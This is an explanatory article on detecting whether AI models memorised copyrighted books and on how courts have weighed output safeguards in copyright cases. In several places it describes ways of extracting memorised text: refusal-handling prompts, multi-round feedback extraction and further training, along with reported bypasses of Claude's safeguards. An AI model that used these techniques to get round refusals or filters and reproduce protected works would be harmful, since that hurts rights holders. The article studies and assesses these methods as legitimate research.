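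Refusals and chat training are another possible explanation, since this test depends on what the model writes, while the O'Reilly quiz needed only a letter. The two tests also used different texts, so their results don't directly conflict. Hallinan and colleagues also ran DE-COP on GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia passages, where its AUROC was only 54% to 55%. The method's good results on books may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

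### Why membership tests are disputed

DE-COP is a membership test, meaning that it tries to determine whether a text was in the training data, not to make the model recite it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* how easily such tests can appear to work. They built simple programs that used only the words in each text, without using the language model supposedly being tested.

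On BookMIA, a collection of excerpts from famous older books and books published in 2023 or later, their program achieved an AUROC of 91.4% without using the model. The best published membership test, which did use the model, scored 88.0%. The program still scored 80.3% when no author appeared in both its training set and its test set. The excerpts themselves contain enough clues to tell the two groups apart, so a high score on BookMIA is not evidence that a model trained on the older books.

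DE-COP's own book collection extends BookMIA. Das and colleagues expected it to have the same flaw but did not test it. Running a similar program on the O'Reilly books would help show how much of GPT-4o's 82% could come from dates alone.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object more broadly, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that a test can't serve as proof unless its false-positive rate is known. This is the chance that the test would still come out positive if the developer had left the text out of training. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders can't do that for GPT-4o because they have neither the training data nor the training procedure, and the cost would be enormous.

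Testing other books doesn't solve the problem, because the model might behave unusually on this book for some other reason. Unpublished drafts are also imperfect controls. Once a book is published, other people quote and discuss it, so a model can learn parts of it without training on the book itself.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a related weakness in membership tests on machine-learning models more generally. The tests often flagged texts or images that merely resembled the training data. Rezaei and Liu describe how a company could use such errors to discredit an auditor's evidence in court. For a novel, the similar text might be another edition or a long excerpt on a fan site.

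These objections apply most strongly to treating a membership test as proof on its own. The O'Reilly result is still some evidence that GPT-4o trained on the paywalled text, and a good reason to ask OpenAI for its training records.

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of proof, including extraction and watermarks. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage unless it was trained on the text. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner adds before publication and can later test for.

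The third is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in the text. A newspaper could, for example, add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the tester checks how probable the model finds that number compared with numbers the newspaper could have drawn but didn't. If the model never trained on the number, its chance of ranking among the top *k* of *N* equally likely candidates is

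false-positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

If the real number ranks first out of 10,000, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 10,000. The test works even if the model refuses to answer, but it needs token probabilities. It also can't help the owner of a book already in circulation without a canary.

### Trying again with feedback

*RECAP*, a 2025 study by Duarte and colleagues, uses extraction but gives models more than one attempt. Its benchmark, EchoTrace, contains 35 books and 20 research papers. Fifteen of the books are in the public domain, 15 are copyrighted bestsellers, and five came out too late for the tested models to have trained on them.

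In RECAP, one model divides each book into scenes and summarises them, and the model under test tries to write out each scene. Another model compares the attempt with the original and describes what is missing or wrong, without quoting the book. The model under test then tries again, for up to five rounds. RECAP also has a component that handles refusals, which by itself raised the average score on copyrighted books from 0.258 to 0.366.

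Adding feedback raised the average ROUGE-L score, which measures shared words in the same order, to 0.460. Ordinary continuation probes scored 0.088 on the same books and models. Most of the gain from feedback came in the first round. For DeepSeek-V3, almost half of the passages that weren't already nearly perfect didn't improve at all, perhaps because the model had never memorised them.

The summaries and corrections could leak some of the book's wording, which was also a concern with *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. RECAP dealt with this better by running the whole procedure on the five unseen books. For each book and model, it found at most one 40-token passage with five or fewer wrong tokens. Claude 3.7 produced about 3,000 such passages from *Harry Potter*, together roughly as long as the whole novel, while the best single-attempt method had found 75.

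This is strong evidence of memorisation, even though each passage is a little shorter than the usual 50-token minimum. But the model still has to write the text, so refusals and filters can lower the score.

### Access that outsiders lack

The best way to test a closed model would be for the company to give an auditor the base model, without refusal training or filters, and let the auditor calculate the probability of any passage. This would test GPT-4o for memorisation as directly as Cooper and colleagues tested Llama. The auditor would also need some assurance that the public product was built on this base model.

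A search of the training data can prove that a book was there, as it did for *Fifty Shades of Grey* in BookCorpus, but not that the model memorised it. The search needs to allow for inexact matches, because otherwise it can miss a copy with scanning errors or small changes.

Public disclosure is usually much less detailed. Rosenblat and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Such a summary may name the main sources without letting an author look up a particular book.

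Court-ordered samples of conversations, such as the 20 million that OpenAI had to disclose, show what reached users but can't establish what the model has memorised.

| Method | Access needed | Strength of proof | Sensitivity to refusals and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a passage | Token probabilities for any text, usually from open weights | Strong proof of memorisation | None for a base model |
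| Name cloze | Text replies | Moderate evidence of familiarity with a book, weak evidence of memorised wording | Low |
| DE-COP | Text replies, and newer books for comparison | Moderate evidence of training, open to bias by date | Low, or none if the model can only answer with a letter |
| Overlap of many continuations | Text replies | Moderate evidence of training, open to bias by date | High |
| RECAP | Text replies, and the full text of the book | Strong proof of memorisation when it finds many passages | Moderate to high |
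| Canary | Token probabilities, and a random string planted before publication | Strong proof of training, with a known false-positive rate | Low |
| Auditor's test of the base model | The company's cooperation or a legal order | Strong proof of memorisation | None |
| Search of the training data | Public data, the company's cooperation or a legal order | Strong proof of training, none of memorisation | None |
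| Sample of conversations | The company's cooperation or a legal order | Strong proof of what users received, weak evidence of memorisation | High |

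## How do courts weigh safeguards and missing quotations?

Safeguards have helped AI companies in court because they let a company argue that nobody is getting a free book from its chatbot. How much they help depends on what the claimant alleges, since copyright law treats training a model on a book, producing a passage from the book and storing that passage in the weights as separate acts. A company can therefore be liable for one and not for another.

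| Question | What the claimant has to show | How a safeguard can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Was the training lawful? | The company copied the work to train a model | It can strengthen a defence such as fair use |
| Did an output infringe? | A reply contains a substantial part of the work's wording | It can prevent such replies |
| Is the model itself a copy? | The weights hold the work in a form that the law counts as a copy | Disputed |

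### Was the training lawful?

In the United States, courts usually consider safeguards and missing quotations as part of deciding fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Two federal judges in California took safeguards into account in June 2025, even though a safeguard only operates after training.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use. Three authors had argued that the models memorised their books. For the purposes of the ruling, Judge William Alsup accepted this and assumed that the models could have recited the books almost verbatim. These assumptions didn't change the result, because Anthropic had software that filtered the public's requests to the model and the model's replies.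 The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user.

The lack of infringing output helped Anthropic on three of the four factors. On the amount copied, for example, Alsup gave more weight to how much text the public could access than to how much Anthropic had used. He compared the filters to the limits in Google Books, which lets people search scanned books but shows only short snippets. He wrote that "this would be a different case" if infringing text had reached users.

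The filters did not affect a separate claim about the millions of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. Alsup ruled that downloading and keeping these books was not fair use.

Alsup did not have to decide how well the filters worked, because the authors had not challenged them. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also left open whether the model's output was lawful before filtering. Within three months, Ahmed and colleagues had bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards. That doesn't prove Claude could recite the three authors' books, but it is a good reason not to treat *Bartz* as a finding that Claude's filters were secure.

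Two days after *Bartz*, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). This time there was evidence about what the models, called Llama, could reproduce. Meta had trained them further to stop them reciting certain text, and neither side's expert could get them to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, according to Mondaq's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

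The Delhi High Court quoted more of this evidence in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026). Meta's expert had used prompts designed to make the models recite. The authors' expert got the Llama model most prone to reciting to produce 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests. The California judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

Fifty tokens is also the usual minimum for claiming extraction, so a researcher could have treated the same result as evidence that Llama had memorised parts of the books. The judge was asking whether Llama could replace the books, and 50 tokens is very little for that purpose.

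The judge thought Meta's safeguards appeared to have worked, but for at least one book there may have been little memorised text for them to block. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes failed attempts to extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the case. Cooper and colleagues had also found that almost none of the novel could be extracted from a Llama base model, which has no such safeguards, but nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book could, so a claim over *Harry Potter* would have produced very different evidence.

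In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the judge called Meta's use of the books "highly transformative" and noted that Llama had not regurgitated any works, according to the US Copyright Office's summary. In a report on AI training in May 2025, a month before both rulings, the Office had concluded that the amount copied may weigh less heavily against a developer that has effective guardrails, its term for measures that stop a model from producing protected text. This is close to Alsup's reasoning, but a court would need evidence to decide whether the guardrails were effective.

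The Delhi High Court took a similar approach under Indian law in July 2026, when it refused to temporarily stop OpenAI from using articles from the news agency ANI. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's work at least temporarily during training. The court held that this was reproduction but provisionally excused it as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. One reason, according to *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* by the Indian law firm Intepat, was evidence that OpenAI trains its models to write new responses rather than reproduce their training material.

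### Did an output infringe?

A claim over outputs needs an actual output to compare with the original. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided in Munich in November 2025, the German music rights organisation GEMA showed that ChatGPT repeatedly gave exact song lyrics in response to simple prompts. GEMA had excluded ChatGPT's online search from its case, so the court could attribute the lyrics to memorisation and not to a web page. The court held OpenAI liable for the outputs.

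ANI had much weaker evidence. It gave nine examples of ChatGPT's replies, but they drew on articles from August and September 2024. The Delhi High Court put the end of training at April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o, so neither model could have memorised the articles. ChatGPT had probably fetched them from ANI's website when the user asked. The court left the question of what the models had memorised for trial.

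The replies were not close copies of the articles either. In ANI's main example, a user asked what the mother of the Indian javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra had told reporters about the Pakistani gold medallist. ChatGPT answered largely in its own words. When the user wrote, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said," it gave part of a quotation from the interview. In the court's provisional view, the mother, not ANI, owned the rights in her words. The court also compared each reply with the whole article and found no substantial similarity.

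The court went further and called the second prompt adversarial because it contained the word "exactly". This use of the term is questionable, because researchers usually reserve it for prompts designed to defeat a safeguard, such as those Ahmed and colleagues needed for Claude. ANI's user asked a normal follow-up question. If asking for exact words is adversarial, so is every direct request for a passage, and claimants would struggle to produce any quotation that a court would accept as the result of ordinary use.

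The court used the same distinction to explain why the Munich ruling did not help ANI. In Munich the lyrics had appeared without adversarial prompts. But GEMA's evidence was also better because it concerned text the model could have memorised.

In the European Union, some developers have also promised to prevent infringing outputs under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against them in the documentation. The safeguards commitment covers outputs, so an effective filter could satisfy it even if the model's weights still held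 the text.

The most closely watched American case over model outputs, the news publishers' suit against OpenAI, was still undecided in early November 2026. In 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the publishers' claim that OpenAI's models produced text substantially similar to their articles. OpenAI can point out that verbatim copies rarely appeared in its users' conversations, and Rijo reports that the US government supports its position on fair use.

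The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agrees, OpenAI could win on training and still be liable for reproducing text that its models never memorised.

### Is the model itself a copy?

The Munich court also held that the model contained a copy of the lyrics, separate from the copies in its replies. A copy in the weights could infringe even if no user ever asks for the lyrics. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in mid-2026.

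A week before the Munich ruling, a London court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and a single image has only a limited effect on them.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They concerned different models, different kinds of work and different evidence, and the Munich court had exact lyrics to consider. A model can hold a copy of one work without holding a copy of every work it trained on. How the weights look isn't enough to decide whether a model holds a copy, because someone can recover a song even if it isn't stored as readable text.

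American courts have not yet decided whether memorised text makes a model a copy. They have rejected the broader theory that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything it was trained on. In an early ruling in *Kadrey*, the judge called that theory "nonsensical". The US Copyright Office considers anything the weights contain to be a fixed copy, because the weights are stored permanently, but Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case in support.

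### How easily can someone get the text out?

Mark Lemley, a law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, predict that American courts will take a practical approach and will probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented the defendants in several of these lawsuits, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but he had no clients when their article appeared.

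Their argument starts with the definition of a copy in US law, which requires a work to be "fixed" in an object stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a brief moment. An ordinary computer file meets this test, although it contains only ones and zeros, because opening it gives the same result each time. Microsoft Word does not contain *Hamlet*, even though someone could type the whole play in it, because the user would have to supply the text.

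A language model can resemble either, depending on the book. Lemley and Cooper divide works into three groups:

- Llama 3.1 70B produces the first *Harry Potter* book and *1984* almost word for word from a short opening, and does so every time under suitable settings. A court would probably say that it contains copies of them.
- *Sandman Slim* does not come out even after thousands of attempts. There is probably no copy of it in the model in any legal sense.
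- Some works come out only occasionally, after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think these are probably not copies either, because the model holds "a set of ingredients" and not the finished work.

The third group is the hardest to justify. Suppose a model writes a memorised passage once in 1,000 attempts and a different reply each of the other 999 times. Nobody would say the model stores the other 999 replies, so it seems odd to say it stores the one that matches a book. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge the difficulty with this argument. Each of the other replies might have a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorised passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. Software that searches for the most probable text might then find it on the first try.

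Whether a work is "straightforward to extract" therefore depends partly on the method. If researchers find a better technique, a work could move from the third group to the first without any change to the model.

If a court found that a model is itself a copy of a book, every duplicate of the weights would be another copy. A company that lets the public download its model could therefore owe more than one that keeps an identical model on its own servers. The court could also order the model destroyed, and removing one book from the weights is very difficult.

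Lemley and Cooper see two ways for a company to escape liability even then. The copy in the weights might be fair use, for much the same reasons as the training. It might also be *de minimis*, meaning too trivial for the law to punish. American courts have applied this rule to artworks that appear so briefly in the background of a film that viewers hardly notice them. A memorised book might be trivial in the same way if a chatbot's safeguards make it impractical for users to extract it.

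Suppose two companies use identical weights, which hold most of a novel. One publishes the weights, and anyone can extract the novel with a short prompt. The other offers the model only through a chatbot with a strong output filter. On Lemley and Cooper's reasoning, the first company may be distributing copies of the novel, while the second may not be infringing. If the second company switched off its filter, its legal position could change even though the weights would not.

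This result is uncomfortable and uncertain. No court has applied the *de minimis* rule in this way, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found the argument usually fails. They would prefer the law to apply only to what a model produces, not to copies inside it.

### Should weak security count against a company?

Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar who co-wrote *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, argues there that weak security should count against fair use, a conclusion less favourable to AI companies. She reasons that if courts excuse the copying because the public can't get at the text, a company whose protection fails should lose some of the benefit of that excuse. As evidence, she cites the long passages that the study obtained through further training.

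*Bartz* provides some support for this approach. When Alsup explained why Anthropic's pirated library differed from Google Books, he noted that Google and its partner libraries had taken great care to secure their copies. Anthropic's library had no internal controls on access.

The main difficulty is deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Further training is an expensive way to get a novel, and it produces a different model from the one the public uses. But OpenAI has sold this kind of training as a service, which makes it harder to dismiss the method as something only researchers would use.

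The quality of the safeguard matters legally in both Ginsburg's argument and Lemley and Cooper's. They differ most over how much effort a court should expect from someone trying to get past it. Ordinary use is the better guide to harm to sales, since a copy that costs more to extract than to buy will replace few purchases. Security is better judged by what a determined person can do, because someone who extracts a book once can share it with everyone else.

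### Proving a case without a quotation

When a model will not quote a work, the claimant loses the most direct evidence of an infringing output and the easiest proof that the weights hold a copy. The company also gains an argument that its training was fair. A claim about how the company obtained and used the work can still succeed, because the evidence for it comes from the company's records rather than the chatbot.

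The authors in *Bartz* had no infringing outputs, but they still won the right to a trial over the pirated library. Records showed that Anthropic had downloaded at least two works by each of them, so they didn't need a membership test to show that it had their books. Internal messages showed that Anthropic had preferred downloading pirated copies to what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

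The authors also had evidence of memorisation that didn't depend on getting Claude to recite. They relied on an expert, and Alsup quoted an exhibit according to which the models had memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". He accepted the claim partly because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, which meant he had to resolve disputed facts in the authors' favour. At trial, they would have had to prove it.

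Missing evidence can hurt the company too. Fair use is a defence, so the company has to prove the facts behind it. Anthropic had resisted disclosing which books it used to train which models, and Alsup held the gaps in the record against it.

A court can also rely on a defendant's admission instead of a quotation to find copying. None of ANI's nine examples showed that OpenAI had trained on ANI's articles, but OpenAI's admission of temporary storage was enough for the Delhi High Court to find that OpenAI had reproduced ANI's work. ANI still lost because the court accepted OpenAI's defence.

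Early in a case, a court may require only plausible examples of copying. The Delhi judgment describes an American case in which news publishers sued Cohere, another AI developer, over 75 alleged instances of copying, 50 of them verbatim. These examples were enough to defeat Cohere's motion to dismiss the claim. They involved articles that the system had looked up, so they were evidence of infringing outputs but not of memorisation.

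Plaintiffs may be able to show lost sales without showing that a model's output copies their text. According to Wiggin and Dana, the judge in *Kadrey* hinted that the case would have gone to trial if the plaintiffs had presented evidence of market dilution. Under this theory, large numbers of AI-written books can reduce demand for human-written ones, even if the AI-written books don't copy a single sentence. Alsup had rejected a similar argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Lemley and Cooper also think the theory contradicts existing law. If higher courts accept it, a model's refusal to quote will be a much weaker defence, because the harm would come from the new books it writes.
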